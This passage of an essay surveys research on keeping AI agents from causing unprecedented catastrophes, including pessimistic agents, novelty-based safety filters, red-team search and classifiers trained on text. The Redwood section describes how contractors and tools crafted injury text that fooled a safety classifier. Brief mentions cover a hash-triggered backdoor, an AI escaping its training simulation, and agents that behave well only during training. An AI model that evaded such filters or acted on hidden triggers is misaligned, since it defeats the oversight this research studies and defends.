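In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) turn the argument from two environments into a rule for action. Their idealised agent assigns probabilities to a very large set of possible world-models and updates those probabilities as evidence comes in. It selects the most probable models until their combined probability exceeds a threshold β, such as 0.95, then follows the policy with the highest worst-case value across them. It may hand the decision to the mentor when, under some plausible model, the mentor would do much better, and it must do so when every policy has a worst-case value of zero.

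One of the robot's models matches the real world until the robot steps on the ice, after which all reward stops permanently. Before that step, this model and the true one predict every observation equally well, so no evidence can change their relative probability. If β is high enough, the pessimistic model stays in the agent's set and crossing has a worst-case value of zero, so the robot takes another route or leaves the decision to the mentor.

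The same construction works for any event E that has never happened, provided that a model in the set could detect it. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent never causes E for the first time, unless the mentor takes the action, with probability at least

1 − (1 − β) / (c w)

Here w is the initial probability of the true model, and c is the pessimistic model's initial probability divided by w. Nobody has to describe E to the agent, or even recognise it when it happens, but β must be high enough for that event. If w is 0.01 and c is 0.001, a 99 per cent guarantee requires β = 0.9999999. Designers can raise w by letting the mentor act for a while at the start, but they can't calculate c for a disaster they haven't thought of.

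The drawback is that the theorem also covers good events that have never happened before. A sufficiently pessimistic agent would leave the first safe crossing of the lake to the mentor, as well as the first drowning. In the limit, the agent still earns at least as much reward as the mentor and almost never asks for help. It can also earn more. In one example, heads gives a reward of 1 and tails gives 0.5. The mentor chooses by tossing a fair coin, while the agent ends up choosing heads more than half the time.

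That example shows a gap in the guarantee, since the agent can bring an unprecedented event close and leave the last step to a mentor who doesn't foresee it. Whatever the value of β, an outside observer would eventually become 99 per cent sure that the choices were biased. The theorem makes it unlikely that the agent's own action pushes the observer past that threshold, so with β close to 1 the mentor's toss would usually do so.

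When the set of models is large, this kind of pessimism also requires far more computation than any computer can provide, and Cohen and Hutter give no upper bound on how long the agent takes to reach the mentor's level.

### Novelty as a second danger signal

*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) presents UNISafe, a robot safety system that combines a danger classifier with a novelty detector. UNISafe uses a world model, a network that predicts what the robot's cameras will show after each action. These predictions can be badly wrong in unfamiliar situations. In one example, a simulated car drove into a fatal region missing from the training data, and the world model predicted that the car would reappear somewhere safe.

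UNISafe detects these cases with an ensemble of networks that predict the next state. It measures novelty as the uncertainty of their pooled prediction minus the average uncertainty of the individual networks. This difference is large when the networks disagree, as when half predict with certainty that a coin will land heads and half that it will land tails, but zero when they all give even odds. A state counts as a failure if the classifier labels it as one or if the difference exceeds a threshold. Seo and colleagues set the threshold by conformal prediction so that familiar transitions rarely exceed it. The system then computes the states from which the robot can still avoid both kinds of failure, and acts as a blocker when the robot is about to leave them.

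In one test, a simulated car had to stay within a corridor, and the training data held 1,000 safe drives and no examples of failure. The system missed only 5 per cent of unsafe states and raised false alarms on 7 per cent of safe ones. These rates depended heavily on the threshold. Raising it by 0.3 increased the misses to 57 per cent, and lowering it by the same amount increased the false alarms to 15 per cent.

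The system did so well because everything outside the recorded drives was dangerous. If the ground beyond the corridor had been harmless, the same 1,000 drives would have produced the same warnings, and every warning about that ground would have been a false alarm.

In a harder simulation, a robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without dropping the top one. This time the training data included failures. The table shows percentages over 1,000 starting positions, and the last column shows how often the filter overrode the robot.

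| Filter | Success | Failure | Unfinished | Overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58 | 41 | 1 | 0 |
| Known failures only | 68 | 30 | 1 | 7 |
| Novelty only, trained on successes | 71 | 28 | 1 | 14 |
| Known failures and novelty (UNISafe) | 72 | 20 | 8 | 38 |
| The same, with a cruder measure of novelty | 54 | 18 | 28 | 51 |

The filter trained on successes comes closest to allowing only what is known to be good, but it did little better than the filter based only on past failures. Using both signals cut failures by a third compared with using known failures alone, but the filter overrode the robot about five times as often, and most of the attempts it kept from failing ended unfinished rather than in success. The cruder measure, which doesn't separate ignorance from randomness, prevented slightly more failures but left more than a quarter of the attempts unfinished.

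Seo and colleagues also tried UNISafe on a real arm playing Jenga. They replayed 50 sequences of actions that had toppled the tower, and fewer toppled it with UNISafe than with the filter for known failures. Seo and colleagues don't claim that UNISafe is guaranteed to prevent failure. The method assumes that the robot starts in a safe, familiar state and meets no unknown disturbance while it works. The world model can also wrongly predict a transition that counts as familiar.

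More data would reduce both the false alarms and the unfinished tasks. Seo and colleagues suggest collecting it with an exploration bonus for states where the ensemble's members disagree. But the robot would then collect data in the states the filter is meant to keep it out of.

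## Failures supplied by search, simulation and description

A danger classifier can learn from more than the disasters the agent has already had. Designers can search for situations that would make the agent fail, ask people to judge simulated behaviour, or use a model trained on written descriptions of dangers the agent has never met. These methods supply examples without a real accident, but they rely on the search, the human judges or the model to identify what is dangerous.

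### An oracle and a red team

*Learning with catastrophes* (Christiano, 2016; reposted 2019) proposes a general model of the search approach. An agent acts in a series of episodes, each of which produces a reward between 0 and 1 and a transcript of everything the agent observed and did. An oracle, such as a quality-control analyst, can judge whether any transcript is catastrophic, including one that never happened, so training can begin before the agent has done anything in the real world. During a real episode there is no time to consult the oracle, and a single catastrophe counts as complete failure.

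If questions to the oracle cost nothing, the designer can repeat two steps before every real episode:

1. Run the agent in every possible environment.
2. If any transcript is catastrophic, add it to the training data with a reward of −1 and start again.

This process eventually ends for a competent learner. But if the environment can produce any of 10 observations at each of just 20 steps, there are 10²⁰ sequences to try.

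Christiano's practical version replaces the exhaustive search with a red team, an adversary that looks for inputs that cause failure. The adversary acts as the environment and wins if the oracle calls the transcript catastrophic. The agent learns from each game it loses, and the adversary learns from every game. A real episode starts only after the adversary has lost N games in a row.

Passing that test means only that this adversary seldom wins. If the adversary finds a particular failure once in 1,000 games on average, it still has about a 5 per cent chance of missing that failure in 3,000 games. If it never tries the relevant situation, more games don't help. Christiano writes that the approach has serious problems and that he doesn't think it can work on its own, although it may combine well with other techniques.

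The oracle can also fail, because a powerful system might do something catastrophic that looks harmless to a person. Christiano therefore wants the oracle to be a team of people and AI systems that is more competent than the system in training.

In the comments, Rohin Shah questioned the assumption that some policy avoids catastrophe whatever the environment does. If the oracle judges only outcomes and the environment can do anything, then for every policy some environment will produce a catastrophe. Christiano's oracle flags a transcript only if the agent made a catastrophically bad decision after plausible observations. Shah replied that the agent then learns to avoid only catastrophes that someone could have foreseen, which is a weaker goal. If nobody could have known that the ice on a lake was thin, a delivery robot's decision to cross it would not count as bad, so the search would find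 no failure to correct.

Shah also wondered whether such training was necessary for a corrigible agent, one that helps its overseers and accepts correction. Wei Dai answered, and Shah agreed, that it might be needed to make an agent corrigible in the first place, since an agent could behave well throughout training and still do something harmful afterwards.

Another commenter, avturchin, suggested training a model to predict the oracle's verdicts, so that the agent could consult the model when there was no time to ask the oracle. This model would be a danger classifier trained on failures from a game environment. The agent would also prefer plans that remain acceptable when slightly varied, which would stop a car from trying to drift between two pedestrians. This margin excludes plans that the classifier only narrowly accepts, but it doesn't help when the classifier rates a whole dangerous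 region as safe.

### A grain of truth

How many tests a search needs depends on how well the searcher can guess where to look. *Online Learning 2*, a post describing an idea of Jessica Taylor's, analyses this for a learner that must choose one policy from a fixed set. The post treats the policies as the arms of a bandit, a standard model of a gambler choosing between slot machines with unknown payoffs. The learner may pick policies that fail during an exploration phase, because the failures are simulated or overseers only evaluate them. It must then commit to a policy that almost never causes a catastrophe.

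Suppose a policy causes a catastrophe in one run in a billion. Random testing would need about 3 billion runs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing one. The learner in the post instead draws some of its tests from a guess about where catastrophes lie. The guess has "a grain of truth" if, for every policy and every input x,

q̂(x) ≥ q(x) / a

Here q(x) is the probability that x was the input, given that the policy caused a catastrophe. q̂(x) is the probability of x under the guess, and a is a known constant. If a is 100 and the policy always fails on its dangerous inputs, on average at least one test in 100 will produce a failure, so about 300 tests are enough, however rare those inputs are in normal use. The post's bound grows with the square of a, but according to a follow-up comment, the square is almost certainly unnecessary.

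The guess can waste 99 tests out of 100, but it must give every catastrophe a nonzero probability. If it gives frozen lakes a probability of zero, no value of a is large enough. So the grain of truth is an assumption about the world, of the kind that the two-environments argument requires.

The post concedes that a guess with a grain of truth for every policy and every input may be very hard to find. The learner also has to know how often each input will occur in deployment. Its failures during exploration have to be harmless too, which they are not if an AI system can escape its training simulation.

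### Clues from weaker agents

A tester can use an agent's own history to decide where to look for failures. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) searched for rare failures in two kinds of trained agent. One drove a simulated car and failed if the car hit a wall, and the other controlled a simulated humanoid and failed if the humanoid didn't stay standing. The tester could choose only the starting conditions (the shape of the track or the humanoid's initial pose), and only from those that came up in normal use.

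A typical fully trained humanoid agent fell about once in 110,000 episodes, after fewer than 300,000 episodes of training. A test as long as the training run would have produced about three falls, too few to train a classifier. The researchers therefore trained a failure predictor on episodes from earlier in training, when the agent fell more often. The predictor took the starting condition and the stage of training as inputs. To find failures in the fully trained agent, they drew many starting conditions at random, ran the agent from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the agent failed.

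The table gives the median number of episodes before the first failure, over five agents of each kind.

| How the tester chose starting conditions | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| From past failures, most recent first | no better than random | 10,000 |
| By predicted risk | 5 | 33 |

Uesato and colleagues compared the methods on each agent and found that the search was a median of 198 times faster than random testing for driving and 3,100 times faster for the humanoid. Including the time to train the predictor, it was still 27 times faster for driving and 61 times faster for the humanoid.

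Replaying past failures tests an agent only in situations where it has already failed. For one of the humanoid agents, replay never produced a failure, although the agent still fell from other starting poses. An agent can learn to handle the exact situations in which it once failed and still have the underlying weakness.

Labels from a weaker agent can make danger scores too high, as they did for the toy car, but a search is less sensitive to this because it uses only the ranking. If weaker agents fail 100 times as often from every starting condition, the riskiest condition still ranks first. A danger penalty depends on the size of the score, so a score 100 times too high makes the penalty 100 times too large.

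Uesato and colleagues also used the predictor to estimate how often an agent fails. They drew starting conditions at random, ran each one with probability √f, where f is its predicted risk, and counted any failure 1/√f times. A condition with a predicted risk of 0.04 is run one time in five on average, and a failure there counts as five. After a correction for the share of conditions accepted, the estimate is right on average even if the predictor is poor, as long as no dangerous condition has a predicted risk of zero. For the humanoid, 15,000 episodes were enough to come within a factor of three of the true rate with 95 per cent confidence, while random testing needed 510,000.

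An estimate that is right on average can still mislead if the predictor badly underrates some danger. A failure with a predicted risk of one in a million would count 1,000 times, but most tests would never include it, so the estimate would usually be too low. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that their approach is insufficient if the final agent's failures look nothing like the earlier ones. For example, a predictor trained on the Road Runner agent's early deaths would probably not have singled out the corner where the agent later learned to die.

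### People trying to fool a classifier

People can invent failures that no earlier agent has had. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) at the non-profit Redwood Research did this in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, using a language model that was given three sentences of fan fiction and had to write a fourth without introducing an injury to any character. A separate classifier with 304 million parameters screened each continuation, and the system kept generating until one passed. An injury that got past the classifier stood in for a catastrophe.

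They first trained the classifier on 166,210 labelled samples, about 10 per cent of them with injuries. They then attacked it in three rounds and retrained it on the results:

1. Contractors wrote 1,492 examples by hand, trying to describe an injury that the classifier would rate as safe.
2. GPT-3 paraphrased such examples. The researchers kept only the paraphrases that fooled the classifier, and people labelled them, which yielded another 12,514.
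3. Contractors produced 4,904 more with a tool that highlighted the words that most affected the score and suggested replacements that would lower it.

To keep the comparison fair, the researchers removed one ordinary sample for each adversarial one they added. They then tested the classifiers on 100,033 new samples, 2,447 of which contained injuries, and timed further attacks by the contractors.

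| Classifier | Misses among 2,447 injuries | Minutes per successful attack, by hand | With the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before adversarial training | 2 | 20 | 13 |
| After all three rounds | 2 | 44 | 26 |

Adversarial training doubled the work of fooling the classifier but made no measurable difference on ordinary text. The classifier had only two misses there before adversarial training, so the test could hardly have detected an improvement.

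The low miss rate came mostly from a very strict threshold. The final classifier rejected any sample it gave more than a 0.18 per cent chance of containing an injury, and so rejected about a quarter of harmless samples. Human raters still liked the filtered continuations almost as much as the unfiltered ones, because the generator could always produce another sentence. False alarms do far more harm when there is no substitute, as with the delivery robot that has only one road to town.

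Ziegler later called the project's results "a little bit disappointing" in an interview with Filan, *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*, and said that the gains were against the kinds of attack used in training. In *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*, Ziegler (2022) wrote that the team had fallen well short of its goal, a system that, as far as anyone could tell, never produced an injury. He also regretted the positive tone of the original announcement.

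After publication, a colleague took about 40 minutes with the tool to write a continuation in which a character's eyes explode and he dies. The classifier put the chance of an injury at 0.10 per cent, so it would have let the sentence through. Adversarial training had not even made it reliable on examples made with the same tool. At an ordinary threshold of 0.5, it classified more than 99 per cent of the held-out ones as safe, although most of them described injuries.

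Ziegler's retrospective gives several possible reasons. The researchers told contractors to push the score as low as possible while keeping an injury in the text, which encouraged borderline cases. One typical example only hints that somebody's throat was cut the day before. Many contractors also found a simple trick and repeated it. The researchers updated the classifier only once while collecting examples made with the tool. Ziegler suspects that much of the apparent gain came from the classifier learning to recognise the attacks' distinctive style. It could then become more likely to flag text in that style without getting any better at recognising injuries elsewhere.

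He thinks better choices might have changed the result, so he does not treat the project as proof that adversarial training fails. He recommends training on the worst failures, updating the model more often, and choosing a task in which only a capable model can cause a catastrophe. A small classifier can miss an injury because it doesn't understand the sentence.

Better tools would still miss some failures. Filan cites an example from the paper in which a model misbehaves only when SHA-256, a standard hash function, turns its input into a number that begins with 80 zero bits. An adversary trying random inputs would need about 10²⁴ attempts to find one that triggers the misbehaviour. The paper's adversary notices the trigger by inspecting the model's weights, which people testing inputs cannot do.

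### Judging behaviour that never happened

Searching for crashes is harmless only if the agent crashes in a simulator. If no simulator exists, designers can train a world model on recorded behaviour and have people judge what it generates.

*Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) introduced such a method, called ReQueST. A world model generates imagined trajectories, a person labels them as good or bad, and a reward model learns from the labels. The agent then uses the reward model to choose actions, so it can learn to avoid a trap without ever having fallen into one.

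ReQueST selects the trajectories whose labels are likely to be most useful. It looks for trajectories on which an ensemble of reward models disagree, trajectories unlike any labelled so far, and trajectories with very low or very high predicted reward. Those with very low predicted reward may show unsafe states. Those with very high predicted reward may expose behaviour that the reward model overrates, which a person can correct before the agent exploits the error. In the experiments, however, the labels came from a program with access to the true reward.

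Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) tried the method with real people in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*. The agent had to collect apples in a first-person 3D simulation. Contractors supplied safe trajectories for training the world model and then judged imagined ones. The agent behaved unsafely about a tenth as often as one trained by standard reinforcement learning. The method still requires human labour, because the agent learns what is unsafe from contractors' labels instead of from its own accidents.

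A world model can also leave out the danger. Suppose the delivery robot's world model was trained on drives over roads and pavements, none of which gave way. When it simulates a drive across the frozen lake, it may well show the robot reaching the far side. A person who judges the simulated drive by its outcome will label it safe, even though driving across the real lake is unsafe.

Imagining more crossings makes the problem worse. If 1,000 imagined crossings all end well, the lake appears 1,000 times in the safe buffer and never in the danger buffer. A classifier that fits those labels gives the lake a score of zero, so the danger penalty is zero whatever the fear factor. A novelty detector might have flagged the lake as unfamiliar before the exercise, but adding the imagined crossings to its training data can remove that warning too.

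People can sometimes use their own knowledge to recognise a danger that the world model fails to simulate. Someone who sees the robot drive onto a frozen lake can label the state dangerous without seeing the robot sink. For this to work, the lake has to appear in an imagined trajectory, and the model has to reproduce the warning signs, even if it gets the consequences wrong.

### Dangers learned from text

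A large body of text describes far more accidents than any one agent could survive. A model trained on it might recognise thin ice as dangerous without any recorded or simulated falls, which makes written knowledge the most promising source of warnings about dangers new to the agent.

In *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?* (2021), Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues used written moral judgements to steer agents in 25 text adventure games. A language model trained to classify short descriptions of behaviour as morally acceptable or not scored the actions an agent was considering. If an action's immorality score exceeded a threshold, the agent subtracted a fixed amount from that action's Q-value. This changed the agent's choice directly, so the agent did not first have to do something wrong and learn from it.

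With the penalty, the agents behaved immorally less often and made about as much progress in the games as without it. But they completed only a small part of the games either way, so the result doesn't show how the penalty would affect a strong player. The researchers had annotated morally significant actions throughout the games. Most of these, such as theft and violence, are common subjects in writing, so these kinds of wrongdoing were not new to the moral classifier, even though the games were.

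How the designer asks for a judgement can matter as much as the text the model was trained on. In the comments on Ziegler's retrospective, Quintin Pope reported that GPT-3 gave the wrong answer when he asked it directly whether the sentence about the exploding eyes contained violence or injury. It identified the injury when he asked it to go through the text step by step, but a slightly different instruction to reason in steps often produced confused answers.

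Nate Thomas of Redwood replied that another model's success was unsurprising, because the attacker had built the sentence to fool Redwood's classifier. He said the relevant test would be how easily someone could fool GPT-3 with the same tools. Pope pointed out that the sentence had fooled GPT-3 when he asked it directly. His result is one example with a model from 2020, but it suggests that a model can have the knowledge to recognise a danger and still miss it when it gives a quick verdict.

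Robots pose a harder problem, since danger often depends on what the objects in a scene are and how they interact. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) introduces the ASIMOV benchmark, which tests whether language models and vision-language models (which take both images and text) can recognise undesirable situations. The researchers generated these situations from real scenes and hospital injury reports. They also had models write and revise "constitutions", or sets of rules for a robot's behaviour. With the best generated constitution, the models agreed with human judgements 84.3 per cent of the time.

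That is useful knowledge for a robot that has never injured anyone, but a danger penalty based on it would be noisy. Suppose 1 per cent of situations are dangerous and the model is right 84.3 per cent of the time on both dangerous and safe ones. Out of 10,000 situations, it would correctly flag about 84 and wrongly flag about 1,554, so only about one warning in 19 would be correct. It would also miss about 16 of the 100 dangerous situations.

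Hospital reports describe accidents that have already happened to people. A high score on them shows that a model can apply human experience to a robot that lacks it, but is much weaker evidence that the model can recognise dangers nobody has written about. Testing that would require a hazard discovered after the model's training data ended, or an invented world with a danger that follows no familiar rules, such as blue tiles that explode on the third visit. Reading about real accidents would give a model no reason to suspect the tiles before the first explosion.

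New combinations of familiar facts fall between these extremes. A model's training text may never mention a delivery robot on a frozen lake, but it may say that thin ice breaks under heavy loads and that delivery robots are heavy. A model that can combine these facts can flag the danger even if no such accident has ever happened. A benchmark for this ability would need combinations that are absent from the training text but whose separate facts are present, which is difficult to check for a model trained on much of the internet.

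Even a correct warning may leave out the fact that should decide the robot's action. An image of the lake, for example, may not show how thick the ice is. If the model estimates from its reading that such ice holds nine times in ten, crossing averages 36 points, against 20 for the known route. An agent that only maximised points would cross. But if losing the robot counts as a catastrophe, a one-in-ten risk is far too high, and someone has to measure the ice first.
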